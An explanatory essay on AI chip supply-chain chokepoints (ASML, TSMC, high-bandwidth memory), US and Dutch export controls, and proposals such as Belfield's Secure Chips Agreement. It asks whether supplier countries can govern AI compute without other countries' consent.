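# Whether control of the chip supply chain makes other countries' consent unnecessary for governing AI compute

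## What are the chip chokepoints, and whose consent is in question?

Compute is the computing power that trains and runs AI systems, and the chips that supply it. Compute governance means controlling or monitoring those chips to set and enforce rules on AI development. Chips are a practical target because they are physical goods from a very narrow supply chain, while software and data are easy to copy and move across borders undetected. A few firms in the United States, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan control the critical stages of that supply chain. A stage with very few suppliers and no ready substitute is called a chokepoint.

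Since October 2022 the United States has used these chokepoints to keep advanced chips, and the tools for making them, out of China. Some people conclude more broadly that the countries that hold the chokepoints could enforce rules on AI computing anywhere, without persuading anyone else that the rules are fair. Others reply that countries under imposed rules will build their own chips, turn inspectors away and leave the regime over time. To judge between these views, we need to know who makes what, and what the makers would want from everyone else.

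### One chip, from design to data centre

The American company Nvidia designs the B300, an AI processor, and other companies manufacture it. Estimates of Nvidia's share of the AI processor market include "over 80%" in MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), a bank's research note, and "as high as 84%" in Clingendael's *How AI Chips Became a Tool of Global Power* (2025). Peddie's *AI processor sales are moving all the needles* puts the leading firm's share at 95%. The estimates probably differ because only some analysts count chips that Google and Amazon design for their own use. American firms also had 96% of the market for the software used to design chips, according to Lin's *Beyond TSMC and EUV*, whose data date from about 2021. Lin nevertheless thinks design is harder to control over the long run than manufacturing, because software and intellectual property move more easily than machines and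 China already has its own chip designers.

Lithography then transfers the design onto silicon. A lithography machine shines light through a patterned mask, or reflects it off one, onto a wafer with a light-sensitive coating. The light hardens or softens the coating, a wash removes the soft parts, a corrosive chemical etches the pattern, and the cycle repeats. A modern 7-nanometre chip goes through more than 80 lithography steps, according to *The Lithography Loophole* (Fedasiuk and Torres, 2026), a report for the American Enterprise Institute arguing for tighter controls on China.

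Printing finer features on a chip requires light of a shorter wavelength. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light at 193 nanometres, and the better "immersion" models put a layer of water between the lens and the wafer to improve resolution. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light at 13.5 nanometres. Air and glass absorb this light, so EUV machines direct it with mirrors in a vacuum. A laser produces the light by hitting 50,000 droplets of tin a second, each of them twice.

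Only ASML, a Dutch company, sells EUV machines. Fedasiuk and Torres put its share of immersion DUV shipments at 90%, and its only competitor in immersion DUV is Nikon of Japan. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, puts Dutch firms' share of the 2024 market for all lithography tools at 79% and Japanese firms' share at 17%.

In *Challenges to Chokepoints*, Dylan explains why nobody has copied ASML. EUV took tens of billions of dollars to develop. Only Zeiss, in Germany, makes the mirrors, and the light source requires both Cymer, an ASML subsidiary in San Diego, and the German laser-maker Trumpf. Engineers whom ASML stations in its customers' plants hold much of the know-how, so a rival with the blueprints would still lack that knowledge. Canon has worked for years on the best-known alternative, which stamps the pattern onto the wafer instead of projecting it, but has not yet found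 a stamp that doesn't wear out.

A chipmaker without EUV can expose the same layer several times with DUV, a method called multi-patterning, but it still depends on ASML's older machines. Fedasiuk and Torres cite estimates that a 5-nanometre process of this kind at SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, has costs 40–50% above those of its Taiwanese rival and yields (the share of chips that work) as low as 20%. A state that cannot buy EUV machines may accept such figures for years, though few commercial firms with access to EUV would.

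A chip plant needs other tools that are nearly as hard to obtain as lithography machines. American firms sell 61% of the machines that deposit thin films on the wafer and 59% of those for dry etching, according to CSET. At the time of Lin's analysis, two Japanese firms made 96% of the machines that coat wafers for advanced lithography.

TSMC of Taiwan makes the B300's logic, the part that does the calculating. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, puts TSMC's share of leading-edge fabrication at about 90%. Counterpoint Research gives TSMC 75% of all contract chip manufacture, including older processes, in the third quarter of 2026, with Samsung at 6% and SMIC at 5%. One barrier to entry is money. The trade paper DIGITIMES, which publishes *Global supply chain*, reported that TSMC planned to invest $45 billion in 2026 alone. Another barrier is yield, the share of chips that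 work. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) records that Intel and Samsung both had 2-nanometre products on the market in early 2026, before TSMC. Yet Samsung's share of contract manufacture has kept falling, and Counterpoint Research thinks it needs better yield to win orders. Intel is American and Samsung is South Korean, so even if they take customers from TSMC, a country outside the supplier group gains no independent source.

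High-bandwidth memory (HBM) sits beside the processor and feeds it data quickly. It is a stack of ordinary memory chips (DRAM) linked by vertical connections through the silicon. The B300 carries 288 gigabytes of it. Three firms make nearly all of the world's HBM. In the second quarter of 2026, SK Hynix of South Korea had 50% of the market, Samsung 33% and Micron of the United States 18%, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026). China's CXMT is not listed in that table, though The Korea Times' *Samsung retains top spots in global DRAM market in Q3* (2026) reported that it had 9% of the wider DRAM market a quarter later. Large new memory plants will not start up until 2028, according to 조 in *D램 시장 1년 새 5배 성장…삼성전자 1위 수성*, and some buyers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's production lines.

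TSMC joins the logic and the memory stacks in a packaging process called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate). It sets them side by side on a thin silicon wiring layer, because conventional packaging cannot fit enough connections between them. TSMC essentially controls the capacity for this work. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), packaging was the tightest point in the whole chain in late 2024. TSMC then expanded from roughly 35,000–40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 to 65,000–75,000 a month at the end of 2025, and memory became the scarcer input. A bottleneck of this sort is different from a chokepoint, because investment relieved the packaging shortage but left TSMC in control of packaging.

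From there the B300 goes into a server, quite likely one from Taiwan's Foxconn, which expects to have more than 40% of the AI-server market in 2026, and then into a data centre. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the AI compute that Epoch AI could trace at the end of 2025. MUFG's note, which credits Epoch AI and the Federal Reserve, puts the US share of the world's frontier AI compute at about 75%, China's at 15%, the European Union's at under 5% and everyone else's at 5%. But chips owned by an American company may be in a data centre in Asia or the Gulf, where the host government decides who may enter.

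### Suppliers, hosts and denied countries

This chain creates three classes of country. A supplier country is one whose firms control a chokepoint, such as the Netherlands (ASML) or South Korea (SK Hynix and Samsung). A host country, such as India or the United Arab Emirates, buys AI chips or houses data centres but controls no chokepoint. A denied country is one to which suppliers refuse advanced chips or the tools to make them. China is the main case, and Russia has been another since it invaded Ukraine in 2022.

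A "third country" is any country that neither leads the controls nor is their main target, so the term covers more than one of these classes. The Netherlands, a supplier, and India, which can only buy, are both third countries. When people ask whether governing compute needs the consent of "other countries", they may mean either kind, and the answer may differ between them.

The market shares above need care here too. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Advanced Semiconductor Supply Chain Dataset* (2022), an earlier version of the data that Lin used, assigns each firm to the country of its headquarters, wherever its factories are. Some kinds of control depend on where a firm is headquartered, and others on where its factories are. Washington also claims authority over many foreign machines that contain American components, under its foreign direct product rule. No supplier country holds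 the entire chain, since the United States lacks an EUV maker and the Netherlands lacks a chip designer like Nvidia.

### What a regime may ask of a country

A regime for governing compute could ask four things of a government:

1. Withhold exports of chips or chipmaking tools from denied countries.
2. Prevent diversion, which is the resale or transfer of lawfully sold chips to buyers whom the rules exclude.
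3. Admit verification, so that outsiders can check that the country has the chips it declares and uses them as agreed.
4. Refrain from building substitutes for the controlled chips and tools.

Withholding is the easiest form of control to organise because only the suppliers have to act, and there are very few of them. ASML makes about 70 EUV machines a year, at $150–400 million each, so a licensing office can track every one. The denied country need not do or agree to anything. In December 2024 Samsung shipped an estimated seven million HBM stacks to Chinese customers, but a new round of American controls then effectively closed that market, regardless of Beijing's opinion. The seller bears the cost in lost sales. Chinese buyers took 70% of ASML's immersion DUV machines in 2024, so withholding is a greater sacrifice for the Dutch government than the small amount of paperwork suggests.

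Preventing diversion depends on the host countries. Once a server has cleared customs there, the host's customs officers, company registrars and data-centre operators are the people who can notice if it leaves again. The exporting government can make an end-use check, a visit to confirm where the goods are and who uses them, but it needs permission to enter and has no police powers in the host country. The rule can fail if a host is merely indifferent, because enforcement requires the host to do routine administrative work, year after year, to support another government's policy.

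Verification goes further, because it puts foreign inspectors or monitoring equipment in places that a government may regard as secret. The supplier's one strong threat is to stop future sales, which works only against a country that still wants to buy and hasn't already been denied. In a regime meant to cover every country, the governments whose data centres most need checking will therefore have the least reason to agree to verification.

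Asking a country not to build its own chip industry is the largest of the four requests. Its government would have to give up indefinitely an industry it might one day want, and trust that the present suppliers will keep selling. Suppliers can make such an industry slow and expensive to build by withholding tools, but this can't secure a promise not to build one, and it gives the government a reason to refuse. CSET judges that American and allied controls have pushed Chinese chip plants towards domestic toolmakers.

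That last finding is about China, as is most of the evidence on indigenous chip programs (state-backed efforts to make chips without the controlled foreign inputs), so it may not apply to other countries. Unlike any third country, China is the target of the controls. CSET dates the acceleration of China's effort to Made in China 2025, the industrial plan of a decade ago, so the controls sped up a program that already existed. China is also rich enough to persist, with more than $47 billion expected in the third phase of its national chip fund.

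China's record could make third countries seem either more or less likely to build independent chip supply chains than they are. India has a program for its own AI processors, but Peddie doubts the timeline, and Clingendael describes the supply chains that India and Indonesia want as less advanced ones. The European Union is bringing chip manufacturing home under its Chips Act, often with TSMC as a partner. That requires good standing with the suppliers, which China lacks. A third country might therefore find building easier than China has, but also have much less reason to build independently.

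### Consent, acquiescence and legitimacy

A country can comply with a rule without consenting to it. Consent is agreement to a rule that a country accepts as justified or has bargained for. In January 2023 the Dutch government reached a deal with Washington to limit sales of advanced DUV machines to China. The United States had already restricted its own toolmakers, which an American official called a "down payment". The Dutch agreement was bargained consent, but not a pure case of it, since former American officials told Dylan that the Dutch would not have acted when they did without pressure.

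A country acquiesces when it complies with a rule it does not accept because refusing would leave it worse off. In October 2023, for example, the United States claimed licensing power over some older ASML machines that the Dutch had left uncontrolled. Eleven months later the Dutch put those models under a matching rule of their own, and so got the licensing decision back. The Dutch government may have come to agree with the United States about the machines, but regaining that decision was reason enough to act even if it had not.

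Legitimacy is the belief, among those subject to a rule, that its makers have the right to make it. It depends more on who makes the rule than on its content. When Liesje Schreinemacher, then the Dutch trade minister, said in November 2022 that "the US can't simply impose such changes on us", she was disputing Washington's right to decide. Someone can dispute that right and still agree that SMIC should not have the machines. Fedasiuk and Torres, who favour wider American jurisdiction as a last resort, concede that allies could see it as overreach.

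Conditional access, meaning chips in return for accepting rules, lies between consent and coercion. Suppose the United States licenses a large sale of Nvidia processors to the United Arab Emirates on condition that the buyer reports where they are and lets inspectors count them. The UAE can bargain over the terms or refuse the deal, so its acceptance looks like consent. But if the only comparable chips come from the same small group of suppliers, refusing means going without, and the condition begins to look like coercion. For a government that could buy such chips freely until the rules changed, the condition is a threat to take something away, while for one that never had access, it is an offer. Two such governments could sign identical terms and disagree about what they had agreed to and how long it bound them.

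## How could suppliers enforce rules on AI computing without consent?

Suppliers could sell chips only to countries that follow their rules. The argument that this would work has five premises and a conclusion:

1. Frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) needs a very large number of advanced chips.
2. Only a few firms can make those chips, or the tools and memory that they require.
3. The governments with authority over those firms can stop them from selling.
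4. Chips go out of date, so a country must keep buying new ones.
5. A country that lost its supply would need many years to build a substitute.
6. So suppliers can make access to chips conditional on obedience, and buyers will obey.

This argument doesn't depend on what buyers think of the rules. If it succeeds, suppliers can get buyers to acquiesce without needing legitimacy. But the conclusion requires all five premises, and each is open to objection.

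### Do the premises hold?

The need for chips is easiest to show for training, the process that creates a model. Belfield (2024), a researcher at the University of Cambridge, notes in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that OpenAI's GPT-4 took 10,000 times as much computing to train as GPT-2, and that another 10,000-fold rise was possible by 2030. A training run of that size would need 5 gigawatts of power and tens of millions of processors equivalent to Nvidia's H100. Belfield concedes that the case for his proposals would be much weaker if extra computing stopped producing better models. It would also be much weaker if better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, made huge clusters unnecessary. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose a global "pause button" for large training runs,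 but they expect better algorithms to make any fixed limit on computing obsolete.

Running a finished model takes far less computing than creating one. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) points out that many more actors can therefore run an advanced model than can build one, and that determined states can steal models. Some developers also publish theirs for anyone to download. So withholding chips works better to stop a country from building new frontier models than from using existing ones.

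Belfield compares AI chips with nuclear technology to show how few firms make them. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, through which exporting governments coordinate their controls, covers a list of dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses). Each of these goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many stages of the AI chip supply chain have only one to three. For the chip supply chain, Belfield draws on *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), which he co-wrote. Sastry and colleagues also estimate that state-of-the-art AI chips are less than 1% of chips made with processes finer than 7 nanometres, and roughly one in 400,000 of all chips, so a government could regulate them without regulating ordinary computing. But they warn that badly scoped controls could harm privacy and concentrate power, and that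 some of the mechanisms they discuss still need basic research.

The number of firms at a stage of the chip supply chain determines how many governments must act to cut off a buyer. The Netherlands alone can deny a buyer EUV machines, but denying high-bandwidth memory takes both South Korea and the United States. The number of firms doesn't show how hard their products are to copy.

The third premise fails if a supplier government declines to withhold supplies. Belfield acknowledges that the American controls rely on Japan, the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea, whose governments cooperate because they share American worries about China or value the alliance. They also have leverage over the United States. In discussing a joint AI project among allies, he notes that if the United States shut them out, they could put their part of the chip supply chain into their own project and slow the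 American one.

Belfield supports the fourth premise by arguing that chips are hard to stockpile, because each generation falls behind within years or even months and a company without new chips cannot compete at the frontier. But old chips keep working, so a government willing to train models more slowly, or to run last year's models, can resist for as long as its chips last. The threat to stop sales is therefore strong against countries that want to lead in AI but much weaker against those that only want enough computing for their own purposes.

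In 2024, Belfield thought indigenous supply chains were "years if not decades away". He notes that the present supply chain took decades and trillions of dollars to build. Several near-monopolies in it still earn high margins although other companies have tried to compete with them. But China may be closer than he thought, and the controls may themselves speed up the development of substitutes, because they give governments a reason to pay for worse chips made at home. Even if Belfield is right about the timing, a regime that relies on the suppliers' lead will need some other support once that lead ends.

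Even if all five premises are true, the conclusion doesn't quite follow, because a supplier that sets a condition must be able to tell whether the buyer is keeping it. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), American export controls assume that someone can check how buyers use chips after the sale, detect diversion through third countries, and stop excluded buyers from renting equivalent computing in the cloud or combining many weaker chips. The controls themselves provide none of these abilities. The conclusion can therefore fail if a host country doesn't look for missing servers or a government refuses to admit inspectors.

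Suppliers could respond by denying chips to more countries. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) recounts that the United States was mainly concerned about certain users in China and a handful of other countries, but extended its restrictions to several more because chips sold there might reach those users. Many buyers in the additional countries would want to prove their compliance if they could. But if a supplier refuses them all because it can't tell which ones comply, the compliant buyers gain nothing by following the rules.

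Buyers must also believe that they will keep receiving chips if they comply. A supplier that may add new conditions next year gives them less reason to comply than one with settled terms, and a cautious buyer will start looking for alternatives even while following the rules.

### When does a chokepoint give power?

Farrell and Newman (2019) set out a general theory of this kind of leverage before the chip controls began. In *Weaponized Interdependence*, they argue that global economic networks concentrate power in a few central nodes, and that some states can use those nodes to gather information or shut adversaries out. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines weaponized interdependence as a condition in which an actor can exploit its position in a network to gain "a bargaining advantage" over others. Under that definition, a state that controls a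 central node still has to bargain, but from a better position.

Hubs usually arise because companies want efficiency, not because governments plan them. SWIFT, which banks use to send one another payment instructions, began in the 1970s with a small group of European and American banks. By 2016 it connected about 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries. A bank that dislikes SWIFT can hardly leave on its own, because a rival service is useless until other banks join it. Farrell and Newman distinguish two kinds of power that a hub gives a state. The "panopticon effect" is the ability to watch what passes through the hub, and the "chokepoint effect" is the ability to cut others off from it. Belfield's proposed registry of AI chips would give suppliers some of the ability to watch.

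A state has the chokepoint effect only if trade runs through one or a few hubs that others cannot easily avoid. The oil market, for example, has too many sellers to have a single point of control. The state must also have physical or legal jurisdiction over the hubs, and states that share jurisdiction may have to act together. Finally, it needs laws and agencies that can give orders to the companies concerned, which even powerful states sometimes lack. Much of the world's internet traffic passes through American companies, and the United States used this to spy on a large scale, but it had no domestic institutions for making those companies cut other countries off. SWIFT has its headquarters near Brussels, but the European Union's financial regulation was so fragmented that the EU could control SWIFT only when its members agreed unanimously on sanctions.

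Advanced chips meet these conditions better than oil does. ASML and TSMC are hubs that a maker of leading-edge chips can hardly avoid, and the US government can give orders through its licensing system. But jurisdiction is more divided than in the internet case, because the most important hubs are outside the United States.

Chips also differ from SWIFT in a way that weakens the suppliers, because a Chinese AI processor is useful to its owner even if nobody else buys one. Scale and accumulated know-how protect ASML and TSMC, but a rich government can hope to match those with enough money and time. The theory therefore gives good support to the premise that suppliers can withhold chips, but less support to the premise that substitutes are many years away.

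Farrell and Newman expected targets to respond. They thought China began to reconsider its reliance on foreign chipmakers after the United States excluded ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company, from global supply chains. They worried more about allies, because allies control many of the other hubs or could build alternatives. In their account, a state stays in a network only while leaving would harm it more than staying, and each use of the chokepoint makes staying more harmful.

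### Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement

Belfield proposes an institution that would make access to chips conditional, modeled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Parties to the NPT may export nuclear material and equipment only to countries that comply with the safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). An International AI Agency (IAIA) would have the IAEA's role, writing safety standards for frontier AI, monitoring compliance, and helping countries share in the technology.

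Countries that joined the Secure Chips Agreement would promise not to export large quantities of state-of-the-art AI chips or very advanced chipmaking equipment to any country that the agency had not found compliant. To qualify, an importing country would have to regulate frontier AI in line with the agency's standards and track its chips. Belfield expects such regulation to begin with modest duties. Companies would notify their government before a large training run, tell it how they protect their models from theft, report their large data centres and share the results of safety tests. Regulators might later approve training runs in advance and inspect data centres. A country that failed certification could fix the problems and reapply.

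The agreement would come in four phases, beginning with a registry. Each state-of-the-art chip would have a unique identifier, and makers, sellers and resellers would report every transfer of the chip from when it leaves the factory until it is destroyed. Belfield thinks reports from Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta would be enough to start with.

The second phase adds a chain of custody, a record of who is responsible for each chip at any moment. If a chip goes missing, the last recorded holder is accountable for it, so resellers have a reason to vet their customers. Auditors would also make random visits to factories, sellers and data centres. Checking a sample of chips would probably reveal any diversion large enough to supply a frontier training run, because such a run needs so many chips.

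In the third phase, manufacturers would build controls into the chips. These could confirm a chip's location, or limit how fast it exchanges data with other chips so that a buyer cannot combine thousands of them into a large cluster. They could also require several parties to approve a training run before it starts. Remote enforcement would matter most for consent, because it would let a supplier slow or stop chips that a country already owns. Each chip would need a regular signed certificate from an outside party to keep running at full speed. This would answer the objection that old chips go on working. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) includes a similar proposal for periodic authorisation, but treats such measures as a supplement to export controls because they cannot give perfect security. Governments would also have a new reason to want their own chips if a foreign supplier could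 shut down the ones they buy.

Members would wait until the fourth phase to cut off countries that stay outside the agency, so governments could build most of the system before deciding whether to use it this way. Belfield presents this as an advantage, because stronger export controls now would preserve the option for later. A host government might disagree, since it would be helping to build the tracking system before it knew what conditions would follow.

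A country might reject the standards and invite AI developers to train their models there, as a tax haven invites companies to book their profits. Belfield calls such a country a "compute haven". He argues that the haven would have to import its chips from the countries whose rules it was undercutting. He asks why those countries would sell, when insecure AI systems built in the haven could harm them and their own regulated companies would lose business to it.

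This response works well against a country that has not yet bought its chips, but less well against one that fills its data centres first and drops the rules afterwards, unless remote enforcement works. It also assumes that supplier governments would agree on which countries are havens. Some of the big American owners of AI compute might be a haven's best customers, and would then lobby their own government to leave it alone.

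Belfield acknowledges that the agreement would encourage smuggling, algorithms that need less computing, and domestic chipmaking. He answers that existing controls already do this, and that most assessments up to 2024 found diversion to be fairly small. China could see the agreement as another hostile act, though he says it would at least offer China a way to regain access to advanced chips.

Belfield also expects critics to call the agreement unfair, as they do the NPT, for allowing only some countries to have a dangerous capability. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, which import many chips, could resent having to qualify. His general answer to critics is that the American controls already affect the whole market and have enough support in Washington to continue. That may be a sound prediction, but it doesn't show that the agreement would be fair.

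### Certification and trade sanctions

Trager and colleagues would use chips and other things that countries want from one another as leverage. They propose an International AI Organization that would certify jurisdictions by judging whether each country's regulators hold civilian AI developers to agreed minimum standards. National regulators would deal with the companies, so governments with leading AI firms would not have to reveal those firms' secrets to foreign inspectors.

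Two trade sanctions would enforce certification. Participating countries would refuse to export specialised chips and other AI inputs to uncertified jurisdictions, much as in Belfield's plan. They would also refuse to import goods whose supply chains include AI from those jurisdictions. If manufacturers come to use AI in most of what they make, the import ban could cover a large part of a country's trade.

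Sanctions often fail because each government would rather let others impose them. Trager and colleagues suggest making enforcement a condition of certification, after some notice. A country that kept trading with an uncertified jurisdiction would then risk losing its own certificate and its access to everyone else's market. Governments that wanted to avoid enforcing the rules would have to organise a joint refusal, which is harder than quietly doing nothing.

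Countries already enforce aviation and shipping standards in a similar way. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits how well each country oversees its airlines, but it cannot ground them. The American aviation regulator can bar a country's airlines from the United States if that country's oversight falls short, and China and the European Union have related policies. In shipping, ports can turn away or detain vessels from countries that neglect international standards.

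An import ban gets its power from the size of the market that imposes it, which Farrell and Newman distinguish from control of a hub. It could therefore still work after the chip monopolies end. But it needs many more participants, because a country that loses one customer can sell to another, whereas a country that loses access to ASML has nowhere else to buy EUV machines. Customs officers would also find it much harder to tell whether AI was used to make an imported product than to recognise a lithography machine.

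Trager and colleagues want their proposed organisation to begin work once enough countries agree on minimum standards. Its board would include countries without leading AI companies. A smaller group could start first, partly because this might make a wider agreement easier to reach. They also cite a study finding that treaties with trade provisions were much likelier to achieve their intended economic and social effects. This supports adding sanctions to an agreement, but it is little evidence on whether sanctions could replace one.

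### Who claims that consent is unnecessary?

None of these proposals claims that supplier control makes other countries' agreement unnecessary, though Belfield's comes closest. He writes that the Secure Chips Agreement needs only a small group to participate actively, and that other states would have an incentive to join "whether they initially agreed with it or not", to keep their access to chips. But he gives more weight to another incentive, that governments will share a fear of unsafe frontier AI and will not want it built where they have no oversight. He also expects the agency to consist of American allies at first, probably without China, so its rules would not bind the main country denied chips.

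The inspections he describes would also involve consent, since participating states would allow the agency to monitor them, at first remotely and perhaps later on site. He recalls that Soviet objections to inspections on their territory delayed arms control during the Cold War, and that the IAEA had existed for more than a decade before it had its model inspection agreement.

The other writers treat the chokepoints as support for an agreement. Trager and colleagues see chip controls as a way to pressure countries that stay outside a standard many others have accepted. Al Ramiah and colleagues would use export controls and limits on chip production to make forbidden training runs physically difficult, but they acknowledge that the international consensus for a pause does not yet exist. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes an arrangement similar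 to the NPT, in which members accept norms for safe development and jointly restrict what reaches non-members.

*Superintelligence Strategy* calls export controls a "sturdy backbone" for limiting the spread of advanced chips. That claim is about keeping chips from rivals, and it does not imply that the rest of the world will follow the supplier's rules. The paper also raises the possibility that treating AI chips like fissile material would encourage China to do the same, which would be China's own choice.

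The strong thesis is therefore an extreme version of Belfield's argument that keeps only his last incentive. It still deserves testing, because a government in a hurry could adopt the controls without the agreement that these writers expect to accompany them. The American controls on China are the closest thing to a test, but an imperfect one. As Belfield described them in 2024, they cut off all access to advanced chips, so China had no conditions it could meet to get them. Its response therefore cannot show whether a country would obey rules in order to be supplied.

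## Do the supplier countries themselves have to agree?

The American controls on China could not work for long if they covered only American companies, because China could buy similar chipmaking tools from the Netherlands or Japan. Soon after the first controls in October 2022, an American official told Reuters that the controls would "lose effectiveness over time if other countries don't join us", according to *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*, an early 2025 study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies.

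The United States can get foreign suppliers to withhold chips and tools either by persuading their governments to adopt matching rules or by applying American law directly to the companies. If the second method is reliable, no other government has to agree.

### How American law reaches a Dutch machine

An ASML machine can travel from the factory in Veldhoven to Shanghai without passing through the United States, but American law can still apply to it because of what it contains or how its parts were made.

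Under the de minimis rule, American export controls based on a foreign product's contents normally apply only if controlled American parts exceed a set share of its value. According to amuse on X's *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, an opinion piece against a 2026 bill to tighten the controls, Washington could not block the sale of an ASML EUV machine to a Chinese customer during Donald Trump's first term because the machine had too little American content. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo therefore had to take the matter to the Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte. American officials showed the Dutch an intelligence assessment, the export licence lapsed, and the machine never shipped.

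In October 2023 the United States lowered the threshold for American content to zero for certain lithography machines destined for advanced chip production. Any American content now brings such a machine under American law.

The foreign direct product rule (FDPR) covers foreign goods made with American technology or software. It also covers goods made by equipment that is itself a product of American technology. In December 2024 the US Commerce Department widened the rule for chipmaking tools, so that it now works like this:

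1. A chipmaking tool built abroad contains integrated circuits, as nearly all modern machinery does.
2. If a factory used American machines to make those circuits, the rule counts them as American.
3. Any amount of American circuitry brings the whole tool under American jurisdiction.
4. The exporter then needs an American licence to send the tool to a restricted buyer, and the Commerce Department can refuse.

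CSIS concludes that the second step makes effectively every chip on earth count as American under the rule. The department has not used the rule as widely as its wording would allow. Dylan describes the December 2024 version as controlling ASML machines re-exported from third countries. By then, the Netherlands had its own controls on direct sales.

None of this overrules Dutch law. *Wat is de Match Act*, an explainer from the Dutch broadcaster Omroep Brabant, notes that the United States imposes its own restrictions, which can also affect Dutch companies. ASML may therefore need permission from both governments. Either government can then block a sale that the other would allow, which favours the one that wants to block more sales.

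ASML also has good reasons to respect an American refusal. It has a light-source subsidiary in San Diego, a large research site in Connecticut, and a subsidiary in San Jose that develops tools for finding defects in wafers. It makes EUV machines under a licence from the US Department of Energy. ASML could not replace all of this quickly, although a rule that applies to any American part gives a foreign toolmaker a reason to start trying.

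An ally can take back licensing decisions by adopting an equivalent rule, as the Dutch did in 2024, but it has much less choice about how strict the licences are than about who issues them.

### What can allied governments do under their own laws?

If Washington prefers that its allies adopt matching rules, they need the legal power to do so. CSIS compared the powers that the United States has used against China's chip industry with the powers its allies have.

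| Type of control | United States | Allies |
|---|---|---|
| On listed goods | Can single out one country | Can add goods to their lists, but generally have no China-wide controls on advanced chips; Taiwan is a partial exception |
| On named buyers | The Entity List, a blacklist of foreign organisations | The EU has to use sanctions; Japan, South Korea and Taiwan have narrower powers |
| On particular uses | Covers advanced chip production in China | Mostly limited to weapons of mass destruction and military uses |
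| On services | Covers help that American people and firms give to advanced chip production in China | Mostly no equivalent |
| On goods made abroad | The FDPR | No meaningful equivalent |

The allies had enough legal power to adopt the rules Washington wanted most. The Dutch relied on Article 9 of the EU's regulation on dual-use goods, which lets a member state control unlisted items for reasons of public security. Japan used a 1949 trade law to require licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment. CSIS therefore concludes that a lack of legal power cannot fully explain why allies have done less than the United States, and that their willingness to act and capacity to enforce rules also matter.

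Allies have found it hardest to act through their shared export control lists. Most of their controls come from bodies such as the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose 42 members agree on which military and dual-use goods need an export licence. Every member, including Russia, must approve a change, and adding an item can take up to three years. The arrangement's founding document also rules out targeting any particular state.

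The European Union has since found a way around the Russian veto. National Law Review's *EU export control list update* explains that member states can now make commitments among themselves, which the European Commission then adds to the common list. The first such entries came in 2025, and an update in November 2026 added more data-centre chips and four types of equipment associated with EUV lithography. European governments can thus control advanced chip technology together without using American law. But listing an item only means that exporters need a licence to sell it. National authorities still decide whether to license sales to Chinese buyers, and the United States and the Netherlands have argued about those decisions.

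### The negotiations over ASML, 2022–2024

The Dutch had kept EUV machines out of China since 2019, so the negotiations concerned immersion DUV machines, the next most advanced. In October 2022 the United States put controls on 11 types of American chipmaking equipment. These partly addressed a Dutch complaint that American deposition and etching tools were helping Chinese plants do without EUV. President Biden brought up the DUV machines with Rutte in January 2023, and later that month Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, concluded a deal that neither government published.

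The Dutch rule followed in June 2023. It required a Dutch licence for machines with an overlay of 1.5 nanometres or less, namely ASML's NXT:2000i, 2050i and 2100i. Overlay is how precisely a machine can align a new pattern with the one beneath it. In October 2023 the zero de minimis rule extended American licensing to machines between 1.5 and 2.4 nanometres, including the older NXT:1970i and 1980i. The Dutch rule of September 2024 covered the same range.

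ASML's sales to China rose steeply during these negotiations. In September 2023, three months after issuing its own rule, the Dutch government granted licences that let ASML keep shipping until January 2024. The company reportedly sent 21 DUV machines to China in October and 16 in November. According to Dylan, China's share of ASML's immersion DUV sales rose from 26% in 2022 to 45% in 2023. China's share of the company's total sales rose from 14% to 29% over the same period.

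American officials thought the shipments broke the deal. One later said that the Dutch commitment had been "garbled or misunderstood or not totally embraced". Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, confronted ASML's chief executive in November 2023, and the Dutch revoked the licences for the 2050i and 2100i in January 2024. The Dutch government had also been surprised by how many machines ASML was selling, and its agreement with Washington was of limited value while it didn't know what the company was doing.

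Sales of DUV machines to China continued after the first Dutch rule, presumably because the model or the buyer was still permitted. By one estimate in Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*, Chinese plants had at least 340 of the machines by late 2026, more than twice as many as at the end of 2023.

Machines already in China also need regular maintenance. In April 2024, Fortune's *US widens chip controls leans on Netherlands to stop fixing chipmaking machines* reported that the Biden administration was urging the Dutch to stop companies from servicing sensitive equipment sold before the controls. Two years later, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron could still service tools in Chinese plants known to make advanced chips, while their American competitors could not.

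### Did ASML give the Dutch any leverage?

Dylan, who formerly led policy work at the UK AI Security Institute, interviewed former senior officials from both governments about whether ASML had helped the Dutch in these talks. The study treats ASML as a "most likely" case for such influence because the company is so hard to replace. If ASML gives the Dutch government little influence over Washington, a weaker chokepoint probably gives a government even less. Dylan coded the interviews by whether the Dutch would have acted on the same timeline without American pressure, what leverage they had, and why the United States refrained from using the FDPR.

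Some evidence suggests that the Dutch had leverage. American companies accepted controls first, and ASML got months of extra sales. Dylan nevertheless concludes that ASML by itself gave the Dutch little leverage. The United States would not have imposed the October 2022 controls unless it expected them to hurt Chinese chip production. The two governments had agreed the timetable for the Dutch rule in advance, and the generous licences ended soon after Washington learned of them.

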